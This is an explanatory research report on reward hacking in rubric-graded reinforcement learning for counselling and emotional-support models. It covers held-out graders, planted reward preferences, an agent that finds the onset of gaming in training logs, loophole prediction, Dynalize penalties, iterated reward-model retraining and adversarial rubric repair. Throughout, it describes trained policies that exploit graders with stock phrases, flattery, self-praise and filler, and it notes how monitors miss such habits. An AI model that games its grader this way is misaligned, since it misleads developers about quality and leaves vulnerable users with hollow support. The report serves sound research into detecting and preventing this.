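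Thresholdout doesn't suit a withheld grader that is stricter than the training grader, because the two graders' average scores differ from the start. A second algorithm from Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, fits better because it answers yes-or-no questions about the held-out data. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. If $k$ bits are enough to describe the answers so far, there are at most $2^k$ sequences, and the probability of a misleading result grows by at most that factor.

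Suppose a developer checks up to 30 times whether the withheld score has fallen three points below its best, learns nothing else from each check, and stops at the first yes. There are 31 possible sequences of answers, because the yes can come at any of the 30 checks or never. If each check would mislead with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is at most about 0.3%. Thirty unrestricted yes-or-no questions allow more than a billion sequences, and reading the exact scores reveals even more. Fixing a stopping rule in advance therefore keeps the check useful for longer. However, the guarantee covers only chance error from the sample of prompts, so it doesn't protect against a grader that overrates stock sympathy on every sample.

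### What periodic grading costs

The reference grader of Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which is 20 and 25 times the price of GPT-4o-mini. Periodic use keeps the bill low because the developer grades so few replies with it. For a grader that costs $c$ times as much per call, the added cost as a fraction of the training grader's bill is

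$$c \times \frac{\text{checks} \times \text{prompts per check}}{\text{rollouts in training}}$$

A medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues has about a million rollouts. Twenty checks on 300 prompts add 6,000 gradings, which increases the grading cost by 12% if $c = 20$. At 3,000 tokens read and 500 written per call, as before, the checks add about $100 to the training grader's $750. Thirty checks on 1,000 prompts would cost about $500, and using the held-out grader on every rollout would cost about $16,500.

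A developer who doesn't need to stop the run early can save money by keeping the checkpoints, grading a few that are far apart, and then grading more of those near the best one.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no grader, the *self-internalization gap*. It measures how far the policy, without the rubric, writes as it would with the rubric in its instructions. At each checkpoint, the policy receives the rubric and writes ten replies to each of 300 prompts. The researchers then compute the average log-probability per token of each reply twice, once with the rubric in the policy's input and once without:

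$$\Delta_t = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Suppose the average log-probability is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it. The gap is −0.4, so a typical token is $e^{-0.4} \approx 67\%$ as likely without the rubric. If the gap later shrinks to −0.1, that rises to 90%, and the policy has largely learned to behave as the rubric describes without seeing it. If the policy learns to exploit its grader instead, it drifts towards text that it wouldn't write when asked to follow the rubric, which presumably explains why the gap widens again.

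In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score over training at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise for much of a run can easily correlate this highly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked, at its closest to zero, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak grader and policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the reference reward and stopping at the training score's peak lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, so the loss was small either way.

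The measure would be meaningless if the replies written with the rubric got worse during training, so the researchers had the panel grade those replies in the weak-grader runs. The scores stayed steady, averaging 0.81 in medicine and 0.67 in science. Longer replies don't explain the result either, because length grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

Each check requires 3,000 replies from the policy, so twenty checks would add 60,000 replies and no grading calls. Those replies equal about 6% of the rollouts in a medical run.

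The gap can't show problems that the rubric omits. It kept closing until the end of the strong-grader runs, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. If a wellbeing rubric did not penalise flattery, a policy could learn to flatter users while its gap kept closing.

### Planted preferences and an agent that reads the logs

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when gaming began, which makes it hard to test methods for detecting it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created known cases of gaming with a test environment called CHERRL. One judge scores a reply against its rubric. A second judge adds 0.5 if the reply has a planted feature, which can be certain words, blessing phrases, praise of the reply itself or a fixed format. The policy trains on the sum, and the researchers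 track the first judge's score separately.

They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four preferences on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The policy exploited the preference in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, each of which is rare in replies to those particular tasks.

The researchers date the onset to the step at which the bonus has clearly separated the two scores and the feature is common among top-scoring replies. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result, which the next table shows with the range across thresholds in brackets.

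| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

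The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in successful and unsuccessful replies during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful ones. Within each task, the policy found a preference sooner if its odds ratio was higher, although each task had only three cases. A likely reason is that training reinforces a feature along with the good replies that contain it. If so, the policy would exploit a preference for warm phrases early in emotional support, since good supportive replies often contain them.

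Self-praise took longest to appear but lowered the HealthBench score the most. The policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted preference, 43.2 after learning to use blessing phrases, and 36.1 after learning to praise itself. On Arena-Hard, the policies that exploited words or blessings scored about the same as the one trained without a planted preference, so a general chat benchmark would not have revealed the loss.

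Wang, Hao and colleagues then built a language-model agent to find the onset from the training log. The log contained the step, prompt, reply, rubric and combined score, but not the separate scores or the planted preference. The agent compared early and late replies, hypothesized what had changed, counted how often the suspected feature appeared, and narrowed down the step where it started to spread. The best version, which used Qwen3.5-plus, was off by 20 steps on average. Four of its six estimates fell within the range of onsets, and the other two missed it by five and six steps. Each search cost about five cents.

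A simpler monitor using the same model judged 16 evenly spaced steps separately and raised no alarm in three of the six runs. The spread of a friendly closing is visible only when checkpoints are compared. An early version of the agent mainly compared the first and last checkpoints. It placed one onset at step 631 instead of 116 because it found only the point where the habit was most obvious.

The agent was better at identifying when the change happened than what it was. For example, it described the blessing phrases as padding with commentary. It also searched complete logs after training had ended, so the results support choosing an earlier checkpoint more than stopping a run in progress. The researchers evaluated it only on the six exploited runs, so its false alarm rate is unknown. Each run also had a single planted preference that left visible traces in the text, whereas a policy trained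 for emotional support could become subtly more agreeable in many ways at once.

### Predicting loopholes before training

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of a judge's mistakes a policy would exploit first. A policy can learn a trick only if it produces the trick and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiplied the number of replies per step, the share that contain the trick, and the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. The product, called *exposure*, is the expected number of wrongly rewarded replies per step.

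With 256 replies per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of replies and fools the judge 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of replies has an exposure of 0.7. The policy should find the more common pattern first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using judges that sometimes accepted answers such as a lone bracket or "Thought process:". The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-acceptance rate in only six. In ten further runs with predictions recorded in advance, predictions based on exposure identified the right pattern nine times, and those based on the false-acceptance rate did so twice.

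Overall accuracy was again a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit a judge. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but exploited one with an accuracy of 0.933 in only one of three.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the judge accepted about a fifth of the early answers. At that rate, an accepted answer in a group of eight has an advantage of nearly 1.9, compared with about 0.7 when the judge accepts almost two thirds. If this carries over to supportive conversation, training would reinforce tricks most on difficult messages where ordinary replies score poorly.

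The patterns were so rare in the original policy, at 19 of 174,760 replies, that Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its fine-tuning data. Chat models already write stock phrases of comfort, so those would not need to be added. A developer could have a reference grader check a few thousand replies from the starting policy and count which habits earn undeserved credit most often. At the prices above, 4,000 gradings would cost about $66. The count would miss any trick that the policy doesn't yet produce. It also predicts only the first trick, and in several runs another pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it.

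## A counselling model penalised for habits found during training

Predicting loopholes before training covers only the tricks that the starting policy already produces. With Dynalize, Baldo and colleagues search for new tricks during training and lower the reward for them from then on. Their counselling experiment is the closest yet to conversational wellbeing, because the prompts come from real conversations and the reward model is based on clinical psychologists' preferences.

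### From a habit to a penalty

The policy started as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a released chat model with extra fine-tuning for clinical appropriateness. Its prompts came from a private set of 10,000 conversation samples. At each of 200 steps, it wrote 16 replies to each of 32 prompts. Alongside this ordinary training, a second loop ran in the background:

1. Every five steps, the system draws 32 replies from the latest batch, two from each of 16 groups. It labels each one according to whether the reward model scored it above or below its group's mean.
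2. A *proposer*, the large language model GLM 5.2, reads the replies, their scores and the penalties already in force. It looks for flaws in the higher-scored replies, because training already discourages the others. It writes each flaw down as a rule that a judge can check on a single reply.
3. The proposer must find the flaw in at least two groups. A second call then discards any rule that overlaps with an existing one. Each round adds at most one penalty.
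4. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every training reply against all active penalties in one call.
5. A penalty that none of the sampled replies triggers any more drops off the list.

The counselling run produced 20 penalties in 40 rounds. Several of them closely match the typical tricks already listed in the proposer's instructions: length inflation, stacked questions, formulaic openers and closers, and templated structure.

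Small samples also limit what the proposer can find. If a habit appears in 10% of replies, evenly across prompts, it has an 84% chance of appearing in at least two groups in a round. At 1% of replies, the chance is only 4%. A habit that affects few users is just as hard to find. If only 2% of users are vulnerable, as in the experiment of Williams and colleagues, a sample of 16 prompts would include at least two of them in about 4% of rounds. Getting such a sample would take 25 rounds on average, or 125 steps, even if the policy manipulated those users every time.

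### What a penalty does to the reward

At step $t$, let $\mathcal{B}_t$ be the set of active penalties, and let $h_j(x,y)$ be 1 if the judge finds the habit that penalty $j$ describes and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for reply $y$ to conversation $x$ is the reward model's score minus a fixed charge for each habit:

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y), \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

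One penalty takes half a point off a reply's reward, which cancels the advantage of a reply that the reward model predicts psychologists would choose over another 62% of the time.

One of the published conversations shows the habits that the penalties target. A counsellor asks whether the client managed to pause when irritation built up, and the client answers, "Kinda took over." The policy trained on the reward model alone opens with "Okay", recounts the client's week and credits the client with noticing the triggers. It then turns to that morning's family brunch, suggests three things to try and asks two questions. On a plain reading of the list, this reply incurs at least four penalties, for the filler opening, the long restatement, the insight attributed to the client and the stacked questions. The next table compares it with two invented replies, using invented scores and a group of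 three replies instead of 16.

| Reply | Reward model's score | Penalties | Reward | Advantage without penalties | Advantage with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long reply | 2.4 | 4 | 0.4 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| "Okay, so what set it off, and what did you do next?" | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| "What was it like when it took over?" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | +0.3 |

Adding the penalties makes training reinforce the short question instead of the long reply. The reward model's scores imply that psychologists would choose the long reply 82% of the time, and the penalties override that prediction. The main question about the method is whether they should, because the objections behind the penalties come from a general-purpose language model, not a psychologist.

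The effect of a penalty also depends on how common the habit has become. If a share $p$ of the replies in a group show the habit, a penalty of $\lambda$ lowers the group's mean reward by $\lambda p$. The advantage of a reply with the habit then falls by $\lambda(1-p)$, and that of a reply without it rises by $\lambda p$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $p = 60\%$, the fall is 0.2 and the rise is 0.3. At 100%, the penalty lowers every reply's reward equally, so the advantages don't change. A penalty can therefore work only while the policy still writes some replies without the habit, and it may not help if the habit is discovered late.

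### The benchmark and the scores

Baldo and colleagues measured quality with *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark developed with clinical psychologists. One language model plays a patient from a detailed profile that includes a life history, current symptoms and a way of talking. The model under test plays the counsellor. A judge then rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five axes, which draw on the American Psychological Association's guidelines for supervising clinicians. On the original benchmark, the best of 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 3.83.

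In the counselling experiment, GLM 5.2 played 50 patients and judged the conversations. The policy trained on the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over steps 150 to 200, 0.30 below its peak. With penalties, the policy peaked at 3.92 and its late average was 3.84, 0.45 higher than without them. The recovered share is therefore 0.45 / 0.30, or 150%. Because the late average with penalties was 0.15 points above the plain run's peak, the penalties did better than stopping the plain run at its peak would have.

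The penalties did not fully prevent the decline, and the run still fell from 3.92 to 3.80 by its last step. The reward model's score was slightly lower with penalties, at 0.92 compared with 1.00. That gap corresponds to a 52% preference for the plain run's replies, so by the reward model's estimate the penalties barely lowered reply quality.

The table breaks the difference down by axis. Its last column gives the effect of a rule about reply length on Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores in the original benchmark.

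| Axis | Reward model only, peak | Reward model only, late | With penalties, late | Gemini's loss under the length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 | 0.47 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 | 0.48 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 | 0.40 |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 | 0.69 |
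| AI-specific communication quality | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 | 1.06 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 0.62 |

Half of the late gain comes from the axis for AI-specific communication, which covers stilted language, repeated phrases, shallow validation and templated replies. A large gain there is unsurprising because this axis is the most similar to the tricks named in the proposer's instructions. The other four axes gained 0.29 points on average, and their recovered share is still about 155%. Compared with the plain run's best checkpoint, however, the therapeutic relationship score improved by only 0.03 points and the clinical accuracy score by 0.07.

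Baldo and colleagues report one run with penalties and one without, so part of the difference could be chance, though a second task makes that less likely. They trained the same base model to write short stories, using public prompts and a public reward model. By the end of the plain run, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. That run peaked at 58.9 out of 100 on a creative-writing benchmark and averaged 56.0 late in training, while the run with penalties averaged 60.8. The penalties therefore recovered about 166% of the plain run's drop from its peak.

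### The habits that the proposer found

In the plain run, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, training reinforced the habit in the same way until step 47, when the proposer added a penalty for filler phrases, including these openings. The share then fell.

The 20 penalties fall into ten kinds:

| Habit | Steps at which the penalties were added |
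|---|---|
| Explaining, unasked, how a symptom or an exercise works | 25, 57, 102, 162, 177 |
| Overloading a question with hypotheticals, extra questions or a menu of options | 15, 37, 97 |
| Restating the client's words at length | 30, 117 |
| Hedging an observation or a question | 87, 112 |
| Reassuring the client that an exercise is easy or needn't be perfect | 167, 182 |
| Filler openings and constant dashes | 47, 152 |
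| Crediting the client with an insight that the client hasn't expressed | 5 |
| Commenting on the client's style or the course of the conversation | 62 |
| Turning to future plans when the client is talking about now | 72 |
| Giving very detailed instructions for a simple task | 187 |

The attributed insights, stacked questions and filler openings became much rarer but persisted at a low rate, so their penalties stayed active until the end. Less common habits, such as overuse of dashes, disappeared within a few steps. No counselling penalty returned after dropping off the list, although one for excessive length did return in the story-writing run.

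Five penalties target much the same habit, which suggests that the check for overlap was too lenient. A reply that explains at length why a breathing exercise calms the nervous system could lose half a point under each of several rules. A policy penalised this heavily may stop giving even the explanations that are useful to a client.

At the end of training, Baldo and colleagues tested both policies on 1,000 conversations not used in training. Over 90% of the plain run's replies showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. The plain run's average had almost tripled during training, which implies a starting level of about one and a half, so Dynalize kept the policy near that level. This is weak evidence of better counselling, though, because the model that judged the replies had also shaped the policy's reward.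 The policy could have learned to avoid being flagged by that judge without giving up the habits. For example, the penalised policy's reply to the irritated client opens with "Got it", which serves the same purpose as "Okay".

There is better evidence that the list describes real faults. Psychologists who reviewed conversations for the original benchmark made similar complaints about other models. One objected that a counsellor had given a severely depressed patient four options, which could cause "analysis paralysis". Others criticised stock explanations, distracting extra words and solutions offered before the patient could suggest any. These comments came from people and predate Dynalize, so the proposer's objections are not merely one language model's taste.

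Repeated patterns also spread to the reasoning that the policy writes before each reply, even though the reward model receives only the reply. This probably happened because each reply follows from the reasoning before it, and training reinforces the two together. The patterns could make the reasoning less useful to anyone who reads it to monitor the policy.

### How much of the gain is brevity

These experiments used a version of the benchmark in which the judge lowers its ratings on every axis if more than 10% of the counsellor's turns have more than four sentences. The plain run's replies were longer, and 12 of the 20 penalties explicitly apply to added length. Shorter replies alone could therefore have produced much of the improvement.

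Results from Pombal and colleagues suggest how large that effect might be. When they asked all 12 models to keep each turn short, scores under the length rule rose by an average of 0.53 points, while the penalties raised the counselling policy's late score by 0.45. The comparison is rough because the 12 models had averaged more than ten sentences per turn and had more to cut. The length rule reduced Gemini's score most on AI-specific communication, the axis on which Dynalize gained most.

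Shorter replies can also be better. Even without the length rule, the 12 models' mean score rose when they wrote less, and one psychologist reported having to re-read long turns several times. It is unclear whether shortening replies requires a proposer and a growing list of penalties, because Baldo and colleagues did not compare Dynalize with a fixed penalty for length or an instruction to write at most four sentences. The model might stop following an instruction during training if the reward model favours longer replies, but a fixed penalty would apply at every step and need no judge.

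They also did not test a fixed list, with the 20 penalties from a finished run applied from the first step of a new one. If this worked just as well, the benefit would come from having the list, and the proposer would need to run only once.

### One model in three roles

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and judged the conversations, so a policy that avoids whatever GLM 5.2 penalises would naturally score well. Judges have favoured familiar text before. When GPT-5 judged the original benchmark, it ranked its own conversations higher than the usual judge did in 72% of cases.

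Baldo and colleagues checked for this by having two models from other developers, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, re-rate the same conversations. Dynalize's late lead was 0.46 points with Kimi-K3 and 0.64 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2. In Kimi-K3's ratings, the plain run fell from 3.85 to 3.59, so the recovered share is about 177%. The lead therefore doesn't depend on GLM 5.2's ratings.

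The second grading leaves two doubts. It used the same conversations, so GLM 5.2 still played every patient, and the three judges may share preferences that psychologists don't have. The benchmark's own comparison with psychologists used earlier models, chiefly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For pairs of conversations with the same simulated patient, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the psychologists' average on which was better 67% of the time, while individual psychologists agreed with the average of their colleagues 59% to 68% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 was thus about as reliable as one psychologist, but guessing would get about half of the pairs right. Averaging over 50 patients reduces the noise in such ratings, but not a bias that all the judges share. Psychologists could test for such a bias directly by comparing the two policies' replies without knowing which policy wrote each.

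Sword Health, the company behind the experiment, also has a stake in the result. It developed the benchmark with academic partners, and three of the benchmark's authors also worked on Dynalize. Sword Health's *Introducing MindEval* (2025) describes the company's work on its own language models for mental health care. The benchmark is public, but the counselling conversations and the reward model are not, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiment. They could repeat the story-writing experiment, which showed the same pattern.

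The simulated patients limit the result further. The psychologists who worked on the benchmark found that these patients shared information quickly and accepted suggestions right away. A counsellor's bad habits may matter more with a real client, who may resent being told what they have learned or ignore a suggestion. The benchmark also leaves out imminent self-harm and other emergencies. Its conversations normally run to 20 turns, and Baldo and colleagues used 10. Pombal and colleagues found that scores fell considerably when they extended conversations to 40 turns. They call their ratings a proxy for patient outcomes, which they did not measure. Dynalize's result is therefore evidence of how a trained reader, or a model instructed to imitate one, judges a short counselling conversation, but it is weak evidence of how a client would be doing a month later.

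### Training on several turns

In the multi-turn runs, where DeepSeek 4.1 Flash played the patient, the reward model's input also included the policy's earlier replies. If those had all opened with "Okay", the reward model might give a lower score to another reply that did the same.

This did not prevent overfitting. With the reward model alone, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, but the score stayed high when penalties were added. Baldo and colleagues show these results as curves without a table of scores, so we can only guess what share of the lost score the penalties recovered.

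The proposer added 13 penalties in this run, some for the same habits as before, such as stacked questions and menus of options. Others were for habits tied to the longer conversations. The policy recapped details the client had already given, praised ordinary remarks as "perfect" or "clever", and closed by asking whether there was anything else to go over. One penalty was for replies that didn't follow from the client's last message at all.

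In these runs, the judge penalised a conversation once for each habit, however many replies showed it. Suppose a habit raises the reward model's score by 0.3 in every reply where it appears. In a conversation with four replies, using it once raises the mean score by 0.075 and using it in all four raises the mean by 0.3, but the penalty is 0.5 either way. Once the policy has used a habit, repeating it therefore adds reward without adding to the penalty. A penalty for each reply would seem to suit a method aimed at repetition better.

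Training a new reward model on examples of the discovered habits did not prevent overfitting either, because the policy learned to exploit the new model with mostly different habits. The proposer can respond to new habits during the same run, but only after they appear in the policy's replies.

### What the penalties cost

The judge adds one call per rollout, or at most 102,400 over the 200 steps. It checks all active penalties in the same call, so a longer list makes each call longer but doesn't add calls. At the earlier estimate of $750 per million gradings with GPT-4o-mini, 102,400 calls would cost about $77. In the multi-turn runs, the judge had to check every reply, for a maximum of 409,600 checks.

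The proposer is a much larger model, but it runs only 40 times. It reads 1,280 replies in total, about 1.3% of those the policy writes. One more call per round, to check for overlap, brings the total to about 80 calls. The proposer runs in the background, so it doesn't delay training. The judge has to finish before each update, so Baldo and colleagues chose a small, fast model for it, though they acknowledge that it still adds overhead.

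The size of the overhead is unclear because the paper's compute appendix names the hardware, Nvidia's B300, but gives no training hours and no separate figure for the judge. The number of calls follows from the experimental design, but the price is an estimate. The estimate also leaves out the largest expense, the psychologists' annotations behind the reward model, which a developer would pay for with or without the penalties.

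## Retraining the grader or rewriting its rubric as the policy changes

A penalty lowers a reward model's score without changing its preferences. Retraining is meant to change them, using pairs of replies that resemble what the policy now writes. Pairs sampled from Baldo and colleagues' starting policy, for example, would contain almost no replies that open with "Okay", so they would provide almost no evidence about how much that opening should affect the score.

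Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the usual remedy as a loop:

1. Sample pairs of replies from the current policy.
2. Have people, or a model standing in for them, choose the better reply in each pair.
3. Train a new reward model on the new pairs, with or without the old ones.
4. Train the policy against the new reward model, either continuing from its current weights or restarting from an earlier model.

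If the grader is a judge with a rubric, the third step rewrites criteria instead of training a network.

### A counselling reward model retrained on its own exploits

Baldo and colleagues already had a list of 20 habits that the policy had exploited and thousands of replies that showed them, which they used to build new pairs. The preferred reply in each pair triggered no penalty, and the old reward model scored it above the 75th percentile. The rejected reply answered the same prompt but triggered at least one penalty. The researchers added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

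The new model was 78.61% accurate on the test set, compared with 78.48% for the old one. A policy trained only on the new model's scores overfitted again. Its MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. As before, adding penalties discovered during the new run gave a higher MindEval score. The paper shows these results only as curves, so we can't calculate what share of the drop the penalties recovered or say precisely whether retraining delayed the decline.

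The flat accuracy is weak evidence on its own. If the test set mostly contains replies like those in the original data, a reward model could improve greatly on exploited replies while its test accuracy stayed the same. The renewed decline in MindEval is stronger evidence.

The way Baldo and colleagues built the pairs may explain part of the failure. Let $d$ be the preferred reply's score minus the rejected reply's score under the old reward model. The training loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(d)$, and the strength of its push on the scores is

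$$\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial d}\big(-\log \sigma(d)\big)\right| = 1 - \sigma(d)$$

The push is 0.18 if the old model already ranks the pair correctly by 1.5 points, and 0.82 if it ranks the pair wrongly by the same margin. Every preferred reply already had a high score, and the recipe set no minimum score for the rejected one. Many of the 15,000 pairs may therefore have matched the old model's existing rankings.

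Choosing preferred replies by their old scores also passes the old grader's biases to the new one. If the old grader overrates a phrase that no penalty covers, replies containing it are more likely to score above the 75th percentile. The phrase then appears in the preferred reply of many pairs, and retraining reinforces the bias.

The labels for these pairs came from the old scores and a language model's list of faults, not from psychologists choosing between the replies. The experiment therefore shows that one round of retraining on such labels did not stop the overfitting. It did not test whether retraining on 15,000 fresh choices by psychologists would have stopped it.

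Baldo and colleagues' two lists of habits overlap a good deal, though they describe the habits in the new run as mostly different. At least six of the 15 new penalties target long restatements, unrequested explanations of an exercise, stacked questions or menus of options, all of which were on the original list. One penalty has the same title on both lists. So retraining seems to have left some of the habits it targeted in place, but the lists don't show how common each one became.

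The policy also had new habits. It asked clients what they had noticed during an exercise they hadn't yet tried, and it ended some conversations with replies as short as "Night." The short replies may be a side effect of the new data. Most of the original penalties applied to added length, so the rejected replies were probably longer on average, which can teach a reward model to favour brevity. The new run's own penalties are an unlikely cause, since the second one was for excessive brevity.

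### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues ran the whole loop four times, replacing human annotators with the same 7-billion-parameter reward model that Coste and colleagues had used as their reference grader. In each round, this model chose between pairs of replies to 1,000 general instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the training graders had 70 or 160 million. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds, so these results depend less on chance than the single runs in the counselling work.

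| Decision in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which pairs to train on | Newest only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all pairs | All pairs worked best |
| Which reward model to use | Newest only, the mean or minimum of all models' scores, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small models; the mean and minimum gained most from larger ones |
| Where to start the policy | The base model, the latest policy, or weights between the latest policy and its own starting point | Restarting from the base model was most reliable |

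In the first round, the reference score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from the base model. When the policy was restarted from the base model each round, the fourth-round score stayed positive at the same distance, regardless of how the researchers combined the pairs. The gap between the training score and the reference score narrowed with each round. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overfitting remained after the fourth.

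Using all the pairs gives the fourth reward model 4,000 examples instead of 1,000, and a larger training set reduces overfitting even without fresh replies. But the runs that used only the newest 1,000 pairs also avoided the collapse of the first round. They had the same amount of data as the first round, so their improvement must come from sampling the replies from a more recent policy.

Starting each round from the latest, overfitted policy worked badly. The policy overfitted again in the second round, and its average reference score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the narrowing range of replies that long optimization produces. If a counselling policy opens every reply with "Okay", no group of its replies contains an alternative for a corrected grader to reward. Starting from weights between those of the latest policy and those it had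 started from gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs.

These results are much more encouraging than those of the counselling experiment, but the two test different things. In the simulation, the model that labels the pairs also measures success, so its errors never count against the policy. The simulation shows that repeated retraining brings a grader closer to its labeller, but a developer still has to find a labeller whose choices track people's wellbeing.

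Wolf and colleagues also discuss whether such a loop would ever settle. They call a reward model with parameters $\phi^*$ *performatively stable* if

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\phi^*)$ is the distribution of prompts and replies after a policy has trained against that reward model, and $\ell$ is the reward model's loss. Retraining on those replies would return the same reward model. Earlier theory guarantees steady progress towards such a reward model only if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the replies.

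Reinforcement learning can break that condition. Suppose a grader overrates reassurance by 0.30 points and flattery by 0.29. If retraining lowers the error on reassurance by 0.02, flattery earns more reward, and over a long run the policy could switch almost entirely from reassurance to flattery.

### Searching for the grader's mistakes

Instead of waiting for the policy to find a weakness, a developer can train a second policy to look for one. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version Adv-RM. The attacking policy tries to write replies that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and another reward model $R_2$ scores poorly. Its reward is

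$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary replies to that prompt, and $C$ ensures that the second case is always worse than the first. The researchers standardized both models' scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and tried values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12.

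The search found that one leading reward model gave high scores to replies that repeated the prompt, another to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and a third to replies without punctuation. Human annotators checked about 50 pairs for each model and confirmed that the higher-scoring reply was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. The attacks barely transferred from one reward model to another.

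For retraining, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an ordinary reply of above-average score and labelled the ordinary reply as better, without needing a person to choose. The target reward model had scored the attack higher in every pair, so each pair corrected an actual mistake, unlike many of the counselling pairs. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working.

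They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the new reward model. According to separate judge models, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with conventional training. But in a simulated setting with a known reference grader, the peak score was only slightly higher than with conventional training, so a developer who stopped the conventional run at its peak would have got most of the benefit. The results are plotted as curves and bars, without the scores needed to calculate a recovered share.

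Using more than about 1,000 attacks made the trained policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to the attacks because they were too similar.

The method depends on disagreement between the two reward models, which is a useful signal only when it is large. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 among ordinary replies and −0.70 among the attacks. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss a bad reply that every reward model scores highly.

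This limitation matters a great deal for emotional support. Suppose $\lambda = 10$ and a reply full of gibberish scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model. The attacking policy earns 1 − 10(−2) = 21. If "I'm here for you" scores 1 with both models, it earns 1 − 10 = −9, so training steers the attacker away from the phrase. The search would therefore find the gibberish, which few counselling policies are likely to produce, but miss the hollow comfort.

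### Repairing a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search to repair each prompt's written rubric before reinforcement learning begins. One language model tries to write a reply that meets every criterion but fails the user. A separate verifier checks whether the reply earns the full reward, and a quality judge that doesn't receive the rubric decides whether the alleged fault is real and serious. If both confirm the problem, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if it lowers the bad reply's reward and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.

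In the earlier example of the woman who is up every night with her mother, an attack might be the reply "You must be exhausted. It's your decision, and I'm here for you on those long nights." If the verifier counts this as help with the nights, the repair could replace "offers help with the disrupted nights" with "suggests at least one specific way to share or reduce the night care". The stock phrase then fails, while the reply with the rota still passes.

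Yang, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to seven rounds per prompt and stopped after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. They tested the rubrics on pairs of replies where the better reply was known, and averaged the results over nine sets. The repaired rubrics picked the better reply in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the strongest rival method. The gain over the unrepaired rubrics was about 13 points on one set of maths problems but only four on ordinary chat.

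Writing out the bad reply was important. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote a reply without trying to make it bad and no judge confirmed a fault. The average number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain came from better wording and choice of criteria.

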